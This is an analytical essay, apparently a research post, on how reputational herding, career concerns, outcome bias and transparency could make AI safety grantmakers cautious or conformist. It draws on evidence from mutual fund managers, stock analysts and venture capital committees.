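Cascades and reputational herding can each happen without the other, as Ottaviani and Sørensen pointed out. They also noted that a cascade does no harm when there are only two decision-makers and the first one's choice reveals everything that person knew. Reputational herding can mislead the second decision-maker even then. This matters in AI safety, where a project may have only two or three plausible funders. That is too few for a long cascade, but a funder protecting its reputation needs only one earlier decision to copy.

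According to Romano's *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics*, cascades rarely occur in markets where prices adjust continuously. When many investors want a share, its price rises, which gives the next investor a reason not to buy. Grants have no such price. The closest equivalent is that a popular project may run out of useful ways to spend more money.

Neither kind of copying necessarily favours caution. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) modelled investors who herd into new technologies of unknown quality, causing a boom and then a bust. If a respected funder backed a long-shot agenda first, others might follow. Copying makes grants more alike, but whether it also makes them more cautious depends on which funder goes first and what it chooses.

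### Standing out on purpose

Some models predict that people will exaggerate their differences. In a 1996 model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, managers know how good their own information is. A bold decision shows confidence in that information, so young managers act more boldly than they should. Older managers become reluctant to change course, because a sharp change would suggest that their earlier information was poor.

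In 2001, Matthias Effinger and Mattias Polborn modeled a contest for reputation between two people. If being the only skilled person is worth much more than being one of two, the second person contradicts the first regardless of their own opinion. Donors could create a contest like this by looking for one outstanding grantmaker to manage a new fortune. Some of the resulting disagreement would be as uninformative as Ben's agreement.

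Which prediction applies depends partly on how much people know about their own skill. In the example with Ana and Ben, Ben would act on his own impression if a private sign of talent raised his estimate that he is skilled from 50% to above about 67%. If skilled people's mistakes were independent, the threshold would be about 55%. Both figures follow from formulas in Ottaviani and Sørensen's comment, which also showed that once confident people start to dissent, some less confident ones will contradict their predecessors without good reason.

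In Jeffrey Zwiebel's 1995 model, the same profession contains both conformists and innovators. An unconventional choice makes employers' later opinion of a manager more variable. Managers of average ability avoid such choices because they would risk being fired, while very good and very bad managers may make them. Similarly, in the earlier example of a fixed bar, only grantmakers who started close to the bar had a reason to play safe.

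### Mutual fund managers

Mutual funds are good for testing these ideas because researchers can see what each manager bought, how well it did and whether the manager kept the job. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 people who ran American stock funds between 1992 and 1994. They counted managers as "terminated" if they lost a fund and then either disappeared from the industry or managed less money. This happened in 15.5% of cases each year.

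Poor returns raise the risk of job loss more for younger fund managers. A manager of average age, about 44, whose returns were ten percentage points below average was 7 percentage points more likely to lose the job that year. For a manager ten years younger, the increase was 14 points.

For managers under 45, losses also affected the chance of termination far more than gains did. Each percentage point of risk-adjusted return below the market raised that chance by about 1.7 points, while each point above the market lowered it by only about 0.3. A bet with equal chances of gaining or losing five points would therefore raise the chance of termination by about 3.5 points on average. Among older managers, the effects of gains and losses did not clearly differ.

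Fund managers faced a separate penalty for unusual choices. Chevalier and Ellison compared managers with similar returns and measured how far each fund's industry mix differed from that of other funds of its type. The table shows the estimated change in the chance of termination, in percentage points, for a manager whose mix was one standard deviation more unusual than average.

| Manager's age | Trailed the market | Beat the market |
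|---|---|---|
| 35 | +4.5 | +2.0 |
| 45 | +2.7 | +0.4 |

The estimates for managers who beat the market are too uncertain to show whether there was an effect. Managers who trailed it were clearly penalized more for being wrong alone than for being wrong along with others, as Scharfstein and Stein's theory predicts.

Young managers also behaved more conventionally. A manager ten years younger than average held an industry mix about 11% closer to the typical fund's, while a manager ten years older than average took about 7% more of the risk that comes from picking particular shares. These differences are modest. Age, fund size, type of fund and year together explained between 8% and 18% of the variation in the choices Chevalier and Ellison measured.

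Other explanations could account for part of the pattern. Older managers are the ones who survived earlier dismissals, and companies may give them more freedom. Companies also market funds as having a particular style, and customers may object when a manager abandons it. Jeff Vinik, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund, faced heavy press criticism for concentrating on technology shares in 1995, a year when Magellan beat 80% of growth funds. A company that punishes a manager for abandoning a fund's style may be keeping a promise to its customers. Funders sometimes make similar promises to donors, so a grantmaker who strays from the advertised programme could lose support for reasons unrelated to perceived skill.

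Fund companies, too, had to satisfy their investors. When a fund had trailed the market, replacing its manager appeared to reduce the resulting outflow of investors' money by almost half, though a similar estimate from a second method was too uncertain to rule out no effect. A funder might likewise dismiss a grantmaker to avoid losing a donor, even if its own staff thought the failed grants had been good bets.

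### Investors who reward risk

Investors' money can also push a fund toward more risk. In the same data, a fund less than two years old that beat the market by ten percentage points could expect extra inflows worth about 71% of its assets the next year, compared with about 21% for a fund more than nine years old. Berk and Green noted that investors chase past performance even though it poorly predicts future performance.

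In a separate 1997 study, Chevalier and Ellison examined how these flows affect the risks funds take. Flows did not rise and fall in a straight line with performance, so a fund could attract more money by raising or lowering its risk late in the year, depending on its results so far. Funds did change their risk between September and December in the direction expected to attract more money.

The 1997 results concern the fund company, and the 1999 results concern the manager it employs. The company may gain from a gamble that puts the manager's job at risk. Similarly, one famous success might bring a small new AI safety funder many times its present budget, while the grantmaker who proposed the risky grant worries about what will happen if it fails. The funder would then need to protect the grantmaker if it wanted the gamble to go ahead.

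### Stock analysts

Stock analysts publish forecasts of company earnings, so researchers can measure each forecast's accuracy and its distance from the average forecast. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, even when those forecasts were equally accurate. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus and tended to publish later than experienced ones.

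*How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?* (Marcelino, 2015), a master's thesis, extended the period to 1983–2013 and covered about 18,500 analysts. Bold analysts were still more likely to lose their jobs, but the effect was smaller than in the earlier research, and it weakened after 2003, when American regulators tightened the rules on conflicts of interest. Boldness also mattered more for promotion to a larger bank from then on. The penalty for standing out therefore seems to depend on the employer's rules and incentives, which a funder can change.

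Both studies assume that analysts who disappear from a database of forecasts were dismissed. But some had moved to investment firms, and their forecasts were no worse than those of colleagues who stayed, so the measure counts some good career moves as dismissals.

Employers may also reward things other than skill. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik found that optimistic analysts had better careers than equally accurate colleagues. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, when analysts covered a company whose shares their employer had helped to sell. These analysts have a reason to lean toward what their employer wants to hear, which may be far from the consensus.

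*Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) found that analysts' bold forecasts were more accurate than those that followed the herd, and that analysts with more experience and better records made more of them. If the same held for grantmakers, pressure to conform would suppress some of the most useful opinions. But the study compared analysts who chose to be bold with analysts who didn't, so making a timid analyst bolder might just produce worse forecasts.

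Some evidence also contradicts the idea that analysts conform too much. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts on average gave their private information too much weight, especially when they were more favourable about a company than the consensus. This fits the evidence that employers reward optimism. Analysts can therefore be penalised for departing from the consensus and still, for other reasons, depart from it too much.

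Herding sometimes does little harm. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reported that analysts herd strongly after moving to a new employer, possibly because the workplace is unfamiliar, but that their overall accuracy does not change significantly. *Balancing Act* examined analysts who competed with better-informed rivals at banks that had lent money to a company they all covered. Those who moved their forecasts toward their rivals' became more accurate about that company and about the others they covered, perhaps because they had more time for the others. Investors reacted less to the copied forecasts, which suggests that these contained less new information. An overworked grantmaker might similarly rely on a trusted colleague's view of one proposal in order to study another properly.

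### What carries over to AI safety

The finance studies show that career pressure can make people who make decisions with other people's money conform, but they are weaker evidence of how large the effect would be among AI safety grantmakers. A fund manager gets a return every month, while a grantmaker may wait years for any comparable result, so a grantmaker's overseer has more reason to treat agreement with other funders as a sign of skill. But the evidence from mutual funds and analysts points mostly to younger or less experienced people whom an employer can replace. Coefficient struggles to fill its grantmaking posts, so its grantmakers may feel less of this pressure.

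The imbalance between funders could discourage dissent. If the overseer thinks Ana has an 80% chance of being skilled instead of 50%, Ben's expected reputation after contradicting her falls from 0.33 to 0.17. Similarly, if a less experienced grantmaker funds a project that Coefficient rejected, a new donor might wonder what that grantmaker could have noticed that Coefficient's staff missed.

Shared advisers might weaken the reputational motive for copying, provided the overseer knows about them. Scharfstein and Stein's argument depends on unskilled people disagreeing at random, but two weak grantmakers who ask the same senior researcher for advice will agree. Suppose unskilled grantmakers in the example always share an impression, just as skilled ones do. Ben can then expect a reputation of 0.50 if he contradicts Ana and 0.45 if he copies her, so he does better by being honest. Shared advisers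 would still make grants more alike, because everyone would start from the same advice.

Small funders also depend on large ones to continue what they start. A grant that pays for a researcher's first six months may achieve little unless someone else pays for the next three years. *Herd on the Street* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) found a similar problem among traders who must sell soon after they buy. These traders benefit from learning what other traders are about to learn, so they may study information unrelated to a company's real value. A grantmaker whose projects need a second funder within a year has reason to study that funder's tastes. Long-shot agendas are particularly exposed to other funders' tastes because they can need support for many years before they show results.

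Funders also adjust their grants in response to one another's, which can make their grants less alike. According to an anonymous account from someone involved, a project received $200,000 from the SFF around early 2023, while Open Philanthropy was still considering the project's application. Open Philanthropy then approved the lower of the budgets under discussion, minus the $200,000. An Open Philanthropy employee, who did not know which project this was, agreed that it is generally bad to subtract another funder's whole contribution after agreeing to fund something, but wanted to know the details. A researcher whose grant was reduced in a similar way thought the reduction was entirely reasonable because they had no use for the extra money.

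Suppose the SFF thinks a project should have $200,000 in total and the larger funder thinks it should have $600,000. If the larger funder subtracts whatever the SFF gives, the project ends up with $600,000 either way, and the SFF has in effect given $200,000 to the larger funder's next choice. The SFF can avoid this by looking for good projects that the larger funder will reject, or by waiting to see what the larger funder does. Habryka, who has been an SFF recommender, prefers to settle halfway between the two totals, which here would give the project $400,000. Full subtraction works against herding because it gives a small funder a practical reason to back neglected work, some of which will be long shots. But it also makes joint funding less attractive and tempts applicants to hide their other grants.

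Funders can also make similar grants without copying one another. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) calls it "spurious herding" when people who face the same problem with the same information independently make the same choice. More than half of the money expected in 2026 passes through Coefficient, so much of the field's portfolio will reflect its staff's judgement. Researchers who know the staff's preferences can also tailor their proposals to those preferences, so that other funders receive applications designed for Coefficient.

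Grantmakers at separate funders may also be trying to please the same donor. Brandenburger and Polak modelled managers who care about their company's current share price and so make the choices the stock market already favours, even when they know better. This can happen with any number of companies, even though each has its own private information, and it wastes more information than herding among companies that only want profits. If several grantmakers depend on a donor who is sceptical of alignment theory, each might avoid funding it without knowing what the others have done. Adding more grantmakers would not help much if they all answered to that donor.

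To find out whether copying happens, funders could record how each grantmaker rates a proposal before and after seeing the others' ratings. If the first ratings already match, the cause is a shared view or a shared donor. If the ratings converge only afterwards, grantmakers may be learning from one another or protecting their reputations. Hiding individual ratings from the overseer in some rounds would help separate these explanations, because Ben has no reputational reason to agree with Ana if nobody who controls his budget can see his rating.

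## What happens when nobody can see whether a grant succeeded

In the examples so far, the overseer eventually finds out whether a grant succeeded. With alignment research, the overseer often can't find out while the grantmaker is still in the job, because the research is meant for future AI systems.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers cannot safely test whether a system would act against its developers' intentions if it had the power to do serious harm. They study substitutes instead, such as tests of honesty or small models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about a more capable system, and experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is systematically flawed on questions like this, including which research directions deserve resources.

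Scientists in other fields make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to drop the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this kind of correction, because a company might release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the error.

Even research that produces clear numbers can leave it uncertain whether a grant succeeded. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes work to reduce ten known faults in AI models. The researchers measured these faults with public benchmarks and automated audits, which they call proxies for how a model would behave in use. They did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

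### Proxies for progress

An overseer who can't see whether a grant helped can still count papers, citations, hires and uses of the research by AI companies. A paper shows that the team finished something. Citations suggest that other researchers found it useful, although a paper in a crowded field will collect more of them than an equally good one in a field of five people. Getting hired by an AI company is a sign of a grantee's talent, but the grantee may have to abandon the research that the grant was for. A company that adopts a technique tests it in practice, but mainly on its current models.

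Incremental research does well on these measures, but a team three years into a ten-year search for a proof may have no results to show on any of them, even if the search is going well.

Proxies can also affect what researchers do next. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) draws on work by Dotan and Milli to argue that benchmarks reinforce whichever approach already scores well. Researchers gain by improving that approach and neglect the alternatives. The paper also claims that for sufficiently complex goals, it is impossible in principle to measure how misaligned a system is. Even if that is right, a proxy could still help an overseer tell careful work from careless work.

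### Rewarding what can be measured

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and the economist Paul Milgrom studied jobs that combine several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. One example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

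In the model, a worker divides attention between tasks, and each extra hour on one makes it harder to spend time on the others. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with measured performance. If performance on one task can't be measured, the employer can encourage that task only by reducing the bonus for the measured one.

In one version, the job is worthless unless the worker gives the unmeasured task some attention. The worker enjoys a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided between the two tasks. Even a tiny bonus for the measured task then draws all of the worker's attention to it, so the employer should pay a fixed wage. But if doing one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task can encourage both.

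A grantmaker who cares about the research would respond less sharply. Suppose a grantmaker divides 100 hours a month between finding projects that will produce papers and assessing long-shot agendas, and the value of the work is the square root of the product of the two numbers of hours. An even split gives a value of 50. If each hour spent on paper-producing projects also brings the grantmaker reputation worth 0.75 units, the grantmaker does best by spending 80 hours on those projects and 20 on long shots, which lowers the value of the work to 40.

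Holmström and Milgrom's advice will be harder for donors to follow than for employers. An employer can cancel a bonus, but a donor who knows that one grantmaker's projects led to twelve papers and another's led to none will struggle to ignore the difference. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to someone else. A funder could put one person in charge of incremental research and another in charge of long-shot agendas, and judge only the first by paper counts.

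The evidence Holmström and Milgrom cite concerns pay. In fast-food chains, for example, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. Holmström and Milgrom argue that a bonus would lead managers to neglect the long-term value of a restaurant they didn't own. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show how strongly the desire for a good reputation would distort a grantmaker's choices.

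### Seeing the choice but not the result

An overseer who can't see results may watch the grantmaker's choices more closely. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, showed that this scrutiny can make the choices worse.

Prat's abstract example can describe a grantmaker choosing between an experimental project and a theoretical one. Each is equally likely to be the better choice, and half of all grantmakers are skilled. A skilled grantmaker always recognises when the experimental project is better, but can only guess when the theoretical project is better. Unskilled grantmakers always guess.

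If everyone followed their own impression, 60% of the grantmakers who chose the experiment would be skilled, compared with a third of those who chose the theory. An overseer who saw only the choice would therefore think better of anyone who funded the experiment. Grantmakers would then have a reason to fund it whatever their impression, and they would pick the better project only half the time. If the overseer instead saw only whether the choice turned out well, grantmakers would do best by following their impressions, and would be right 62.5% of the time.

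Letting the overseer see the result as well as the choice doesn't fully solve the problem in this example. A grantmaker who funds the experiment ends with a reputation of 0.67 if that was the right choice and 0.50 if it was wrong. Funding the theory leaves them with 0.50 if it was right and zero if it was wrong. But seeing some of the choices doesn't cause the problem if the overseer learns the results often enough. The table shows how often that is, using Prat's numbers and assuming that the overseer's chances of seeing the choice and the result are independent.

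| Chance that the overseer learns the result | Highest chance of seeing the choice before grantmakers conform |
|---|---|
| 100% | 23% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 10% | 2.5% |

Prat proved that this limit never falls as results become easier to see, because "conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure".

Pressure to conform can also push grantmakers away from the cautious option. If donors saw spotting good theory as a sign of talent, grantmakers would have a reason to fund theory whatever they themselves believed. The pressure weakens when skill is useful for both kinds of project. If skilled grantmakers recognised the better theoretical project at least 75% of the time, and the overseer always learned the results, grantmakers could follow their impressions even if every choice were visible.

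Donors who read a public list of grants can see at once what a grantmaker chose, but may wait years to learn whether it worked, which is close to the situation that worried Prat. Prat suggests revealing decisions only when people can begin to judge their consequences, and notes that Sweden gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government implements it. For alignment research, that could mean hiding grants for a decade. Applicants would have little idea what a funder wanted, and donors would have to trust the funder blindly. A grantmaker's manager would also still see every recommendation, even if the public didn't.

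A written explanation of each grant shows donors the grantmaker's reasons, which they can't see in Prat's model. If donors can't judge those reasons, having to write them down may favour projects that are easy to explain. A grantmaker can make the case for measuring a monitor's error rate in a paragraph, but might need fifty pages to make the case for a new branch of mathematics, and few donors could follow them.

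Evidence from finance gives Prat's argument some support. A 1992 study by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues suggested that American pension funds performed worse than mutual funds, even though professionals monitored the pension funds closely. Those professionals discussed strategy with the fund managers, while mutual fund investors mostly looked at returns. Prat treats the finding as consistent with his model. But pension funds and mutual funds differ in other ways, so the study can't show that discussing strategy caused the pension funds' worse performance.

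Fox and Van Weelden showed in *Costly transparency* that seeing results can also leave the principal worse off when one kind of mistake does much more harm than another. An expert who expects someone to check the result may choose whatever is most likely to prove correct. If a proposal has a 2% chance of success, the safest prediction is that it will fail, even if missing a success would do far more harm than funding dozens of failures.

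### Blame for bad luck

When a result does arrive, the overseer may give it more weight than it deserves as evidence of whether the decision was good. This is called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for it in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by giving people all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation on a man. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy by five years, but 8% of patients died from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. When the researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should affect such ratings, seven said no, but those seven also rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

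*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of the experiment online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of the story. Participants rated successful decisions 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than failed ones, a larger gap than in the original.

Baron and Hershey's fifth experiment comes closer to the question of who gets to keep making decisions. In it, 111 students imagined that a classmate had twice chosen a deck of cards for both of them. Each time, the student and the classmate would each win $20 if a card drawn from that deck was red. The students then said whether they would let the classmate make two more choices.

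| Classmate's results | More willing | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won twice | 18 | 1 | 37 |
| Lost twice | 5 | 20 | 30 |

Most students didn't change their minds, but those who did usually followed the results, even when the losing classmate had chosen more sensibly by abandoning a deck of unknown composition after it produced a black card.

*Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013) tested whether people would act on this bias when real money was involved. In the main experiment, which had 304 participants, one person (the agent) chose between a lottery and a sure payment on behalf of another (the principal). The experimenters rolled a die in public, so the principal learned whether the lottery had won even if the agent had turned it down. The principal then allocated up to $15 of the experimenters' money between the agent and a third participant, and could not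 keep any of it.

With the quality of the choice and the principal's own payoff held constant, agents who chose the lottery received $4.42 more when it won than when it lost. Agents who chose the sure payment received $1.67 more when the lottery would have lost than when it would have won. When principals had to give up a dollar of their own for every dollar they awarded, the differences shrank to about $2.51 and $0.79.

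These estimates suggest that blame for bad luck especially discourages bets that are unlikely to win. If a lottery and a sure payment have the same expected value, an agent who chooses a lottery with a 25% chance of winning can expect about $2 less from the principal than one who chooses the sure payment. If the chance of winning is 75%, the agent who chooses the lottery can expect about $1 more. This rough calculation leaves out evidence that principals were relatively more generous when an unlikely bet won.

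Grantmakers who play safe may avoid blame more easily than the agents in the experiment, because donors rarely learn what a rejected long-shot project would have achieved. In the experiment, the principals always saw what the lottery would have paid.

Gurdal and colleagues partly defend the principals. In ordinary life, people often can't see how carefully someone made a decision, and rewarding good results gives that person a reason to take care. The principals may have carried this habit into an experiment where it made no sense. A donor who never held failure against anyone would avoid the harm the habit does, but would also give grantees less reason to take care.

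Even a small outcome bias could affect grantmaking. In the earlier worked example, a fair overseer's belief was 0.48 after a long shot failed, just above the 0.45 needed for the grantmaker to keep discretion. If outcome bias lowered that belief by 0.04, the grantmaker would lose discretion. Experienced overseers who know their grantmakers well may be less biased than students judging a stranger.

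### Projects that run too long

Reputation can also keep a funded long shot going too long. Halac and Kremer's model, in which outsiders see only whether a project continues, predicts when this will happen.

In the main version of the model, a bad project eventually suffers a failure that only the manager sees, and a good project never does. Outsiders expect the manager to stop after a failure, so the longer the project lasts, the more confident they become that it is good. If the manager stops, they conclude that it was bad. At some point the manager has so much reputation to lose that continuing a project they know is bad seems better than admitting the failure.

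Halac and Kremer illustrate this with a project that has a 60% chance of being good. If one unit of time in their example is a year, the manager cancels the project if a failure occurs in the first ten months, but after that never cancels it, even if a failure occurs. About 21% of bad projects get past ten months. A project that looks more promising at the start sooner becomes too embarrassing to cancel. If the chance of being good starts at 70%, the manager will cancel only in the first seven months, and 33% of bad projects get past that point.

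Long-shot research is closer to another version of the model, in which the manager learns from breakthroughs. Suppose an agenda has a 20% chance of being fruitful, and a fruitful agenda has a 30% chance of a breakthrough each year. After five years without one, the chance that the agenda is fruitful falls to about 4%. Outsiders don't know there has been no breakthrough, and they take continued funding as a sign that the manager has seen something encouraging. The manager therefore keeps funding the agenda for longer than they should.

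Public information about a project's initial prospects always helps in the version where managers learn from breakthroughs. When they learn from failures, an imprecise assessment can make things worse, because a favourable one makes it more damaging to admit failure later.

Research grants usually end on a fixed date, which should reduce the problem. A grantmaker can let a grant expire without announcing that it failed, and outsiders may not infer failure if researchers often move on for other reasons. The pressure is probably greater when a funder has publicly backed an agenda for years and the researchers working on it have no other funding.

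A grantmaker could therefore be too slow both to start funding long shots and to stop. This makes it harder to judge a funder's ambition from its spending, because a large budget for long-shot agendas might consist mostly of renewals that nobody wanted to refuse.

### Whether hidden failure protects grantmakers

The lack of clear results might make long shots safer for a grantmaker's career, because nobody can punish a failure they never see. The worked example supports this up to a point. If the overseer knows that a long shot will show no result for years, funding it leaves their estimate of the probability that the grantmaker is skilled at 0.50. If the grantmaker keeps discretion whenever that estimate is at least 0.50, they are certain to keep it after funding the long shot, but have only an 80% chance of keeping it after a safe grant whose result is visible.

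Liu and Sanyal (2011), in *When Second Opinions Hurt*, found a similar effect in a model of policy advice. An expert recommends a reform, but the decision-maker may cancel it after bad early news and never learn whether it would have worked. Because the reform might be canceled, less well-informed experts recommend it more often. A grantmaker might likewise take more risks with small pilot grants that a funder can end early, though some of the extra risks would be bad.

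The protection disappears if the grantmaker has to improve their reputation. A successful safe grant raises the overseer's belief to 0.56, while an unresolved long shot leaves it at 0.50. If the grantmaker needs 0.55 to keep discretion, perhaps because another grantmaker already has some visible successes, the safe grant still gives them an 80% chance of keeping it. The long shot gives them no chance, because any breakthrough would come after the overseer has decided.

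The overseer also has to understand that no result is due yet. A donor who sees three years without a paper may mistake the grant for a safe project that failed. Hidden failure therefore best protects established grantmakers with patient, well-informed overseers. A new grantmaker who must impress a donor within two years still has a strong reason to fund something that will produce a paper by then.

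## What venture capital shows about tolerating failure

Venture capital firms invest other people's money in young companies, most of which disappoint. A partner at one of these firms can back a string of failures and still have an excellent career, partly because of how the firms are paid.

### How a venture fund works

A venture firm raises a fund from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments. The fund usually lasts about ten years. The partners choose start-ups in the first few years, then help them grow and eventually sell the fund's stakes. If the first few start-ups fail, investors generally still can't withdraw their money. The firm charges an annual fee, often around 2% of the fund, and keeps a share of the total profit, commonly 20%.

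Suppose a $100 million fund puts $4 million into each of 25 start-ups and makes a profit overall, of which the partners receive 20%. One more complete failure would cost the fund $4 million and the partners $0.8 million. Missing a start-up that would have returned 50 times the investment would cost the fund $196 million and the partners $39.2 million, as much as 49 complete failures. If the fund loses money overall, the partners get no share of profit but don't have to repay the investors, so further losses cost them nothing directly.

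Venture firms also limit the cost of failure by paying start-ups in stages and stopping when results are poor. A start-up that looks hopeless after a year may have used only a small part of the money it would have needed.

Venture capital returns are uneven. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf reported in 2014 that over half of venture-backed start-ups fail completely, while a few produce enormous returns. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) reports, citing Sahlman (2010), that as many as 60% of investments returned less than they cost, while about 10% produced 85% of the returns.

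Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999 and sold its stake for $4 billion in 2005. Bessemer Ventures also had a chance to invest because Google's founders were renting a garage from a friend of David Cowan, a Bessemer partner. Cowan reportedly asked how to leave the house without going near the garage. Bessemer's website lists Google among the successful companies it turned down, along with Apple, Intel and eBay. Everyone can see what those companies became, which is seldom true of a rejected alignment project.

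### Young firms in a hurry

A venture firm has to raise a new fund every few years, often before most of the start-ups in its last one have succeeded or failed. Established firms can point to earlier funds, but a new firm has to persuade investors with the results it has so far, and a stock market listing is one of the most visible.

Gompers (1996), in *Grandstanding in the venture capital industry*, tested whether young venture firms list companies too early to build a reputation and raise money. In a sample of 433 listings, companies backed by young firms were younger than those backed by established firms, and their shares were sold at a larger discount to the price the market then paid. The young firms had also spent less time on the companies' boards and held smaller stakes.

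An invented example shows why a firm might do this. A young firm's stake in a start-up is worth $12 million if the company lists now and $20 million if it waits two years. Waiting would earn the partners another $1.6 million, their 20% share of the extra $8 million. But if listing early lets them raise a new $100 million fund, a 2% fee brings in $2 million a year. The partners are better off listing now, while their existing investors miss out on $6.4 million.

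Young firms may also have weaker companies to choose from, which could explain some of the underpricing. Still, the pattern fits the theory well, and it shows that a share of the profit doesn't remove the pressure to impress investors. That pressure affects both when the partners want a result and how much risk they take. A new grantmaker might similarly push a research team to publish a modest finding before the next fundraising round, even if two more years of work could produce something much better.

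The people who choose venture funds for large institutions also have careers to protect. The Colibri Institute's *Why EVCMs Matter* (2026), which argues for backing new venture managers, says that an investment in a famous firm such as Sequoia is defensible whatever happens, but that a failed investment in a first-time fund can damage a career. This is advocacy and not a test, but it describes the same incentive as Scharfstein and Stein, applied to the people who choose the fund managers.

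### Riskier bets when money is plentiful

Venture investors take more risk at some times than at others. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004, and followed them until the end of 2010. They compared start-ups first funded in quarters when more companies were getting first funding with those first funded when fewer were.

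Start-ups from a fairly busy quarter (the 75th percentile) had a 35% chance of bankruptcy, compared with 20% for those from a fairly quiet one (the 25th). But among start-ups that eventually listed on the stock market, those from the busier quarter were worth about $54 million more. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Carelessness alone would have produced more failures without bigger successes, so investors seem to have been making riskier bets in busy quarters and not just worse ones.

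The same investors changed what they funded as conditions changed, so inexperienced investors entering during booms don't fully explain the result. The bigger successes came mainly from experienced investors. Less experienced investors also had more failures in busy periods, but their successes were not clearly larger.

Booms might occur when there are more risky, promising technologies to invest in. To check this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the amount of money raised one to two years earlier by buyout funds, which invest in established companies. Pension funds and endowments often set a single allocation for buyout and venture funds, so a good period for buyout funds brings venture firms more money for reasons that have little to do with new technology. When they looked only at this part of the money, the shift toward riskier start-ups was even larger. The method assumes that buyout fundraising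 doesn't predict how risky new inventions will be two years later, which is plausible but hard to prove.

Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot markets "everything that would have been funded before gets funded", and more radical ideas get money as well. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf favour an explanation based on the availability of future funding, not on reputation. A novel start-up usually needs several rounds of funding before anyone knows whether it works. If investors expect money to be scarce later, they avoid companies that might run out of it halfway.

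The same problem could make a grantmaker cautious. In the first long-shot example, the incremental project had an expected value of 8 units and the long shot 20. Suppose the long shot is worthless unless another funder continues it. If the chance of that is below 40%, the incremental project is the better grant, even for a grantmaker who doesn't care about their reputation. A field with few funders could therefore look timid for a good reason.

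If this carries over, the money now heading for AI safety should lead to more long-shot grants, even if grantmakers are judged the same way as before. But grantmakers would have to expect the money to last, and the Anthropic founders can revoke their pledges.

### Letting one partner decide

Venture firms also differ from most grant committees in how they vote. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 of the largest American venture firms, and 35 replied. For seed investments, the earliest kind, 60% let a single partner approve a deal whatever the others thought. Another 30% let one partner approve it unless someone vetoed it. Vetoes seem to have been rare, since at 90% of the firms one enthusiastic partner was enough to win the others' votes.

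At the next stage, only 20% of firms let one champion decide, and the share was even lower for mature start-ups. Most of the firms invest at every stage, so the same partners were using different rules for different kinds of investment. *Catching outliers*, the later version of the study by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, reports that firms said they used the champion rule to catch outliers.

This could work because, in their model, a start-up's value is the sum of several traits, such as its technology, its market and its team, and each partner can judge only one of them. Suppose an investment costs 20 units. One start-up has technology worth 40 and four other traits worth −2 each, for a total of 32. Another has five traits worth 6 each, for a total of 30. If partners vote on what they can see, a majority will reject the first and approve the second. Under a champion rule, the firm can fund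 the first but may miss the second, because no partner sees anything remarkable in it.

How uneven the returns are determines which mistake matters more. A spectacular total usually comes from one spectacular trait and several ordinary ones when extreme values are common enough. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that averaging partners' scores produces "the mush in the middle". If extreme values are rare, a very good total usually comes from several good traits, and a majority vote does better.

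Actual returns fit this account. Malenko and colleagues studied 8,603 investment rounds in American start-ups. At least three-quarters of seed rounds returned nothing, but a seed round at the 99th percentile returned 125 times the investment. From the third main round onward, a round at the 99th percentile returned 20 times the investment.

They also calculated how a five-partner firm would do under different rules, with returns roughly as uneven as those in venture capital.

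| Votes needed to invest | Chance that at least one of 25 investments returns ten times its cost |
|---|---|
| One | 56% |
| Three | 20% |
| Five | 15% |

These numbers exaggerate the advantage of the champion rule, because the calculation assumes that partners' opinions are completely independent.

Career concerns can undermine the champion rule. A partner who wants a promotion may put too much weight on their own opinion to look important, and champion a pet project that the firm should reject. If this tendency is strong enough, the firm does better with a majority vote. Malenko and colleagues suggest this is one reason large companies don't seem to use champion rules for their own research projects. Some research funders give reviewers a similar power, known as a golden ticket.

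### A test inside one accelerator

Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, tested the champion rule with three years of records from an American accelerator, a programme that invests in start-ups and trains their founders. A venture firm ran the accelerator, and one of its employees screened out weak applications. The firm's judges scored the rest, and the firm chose the start-ups with the highest average score after two rounds of interviews.

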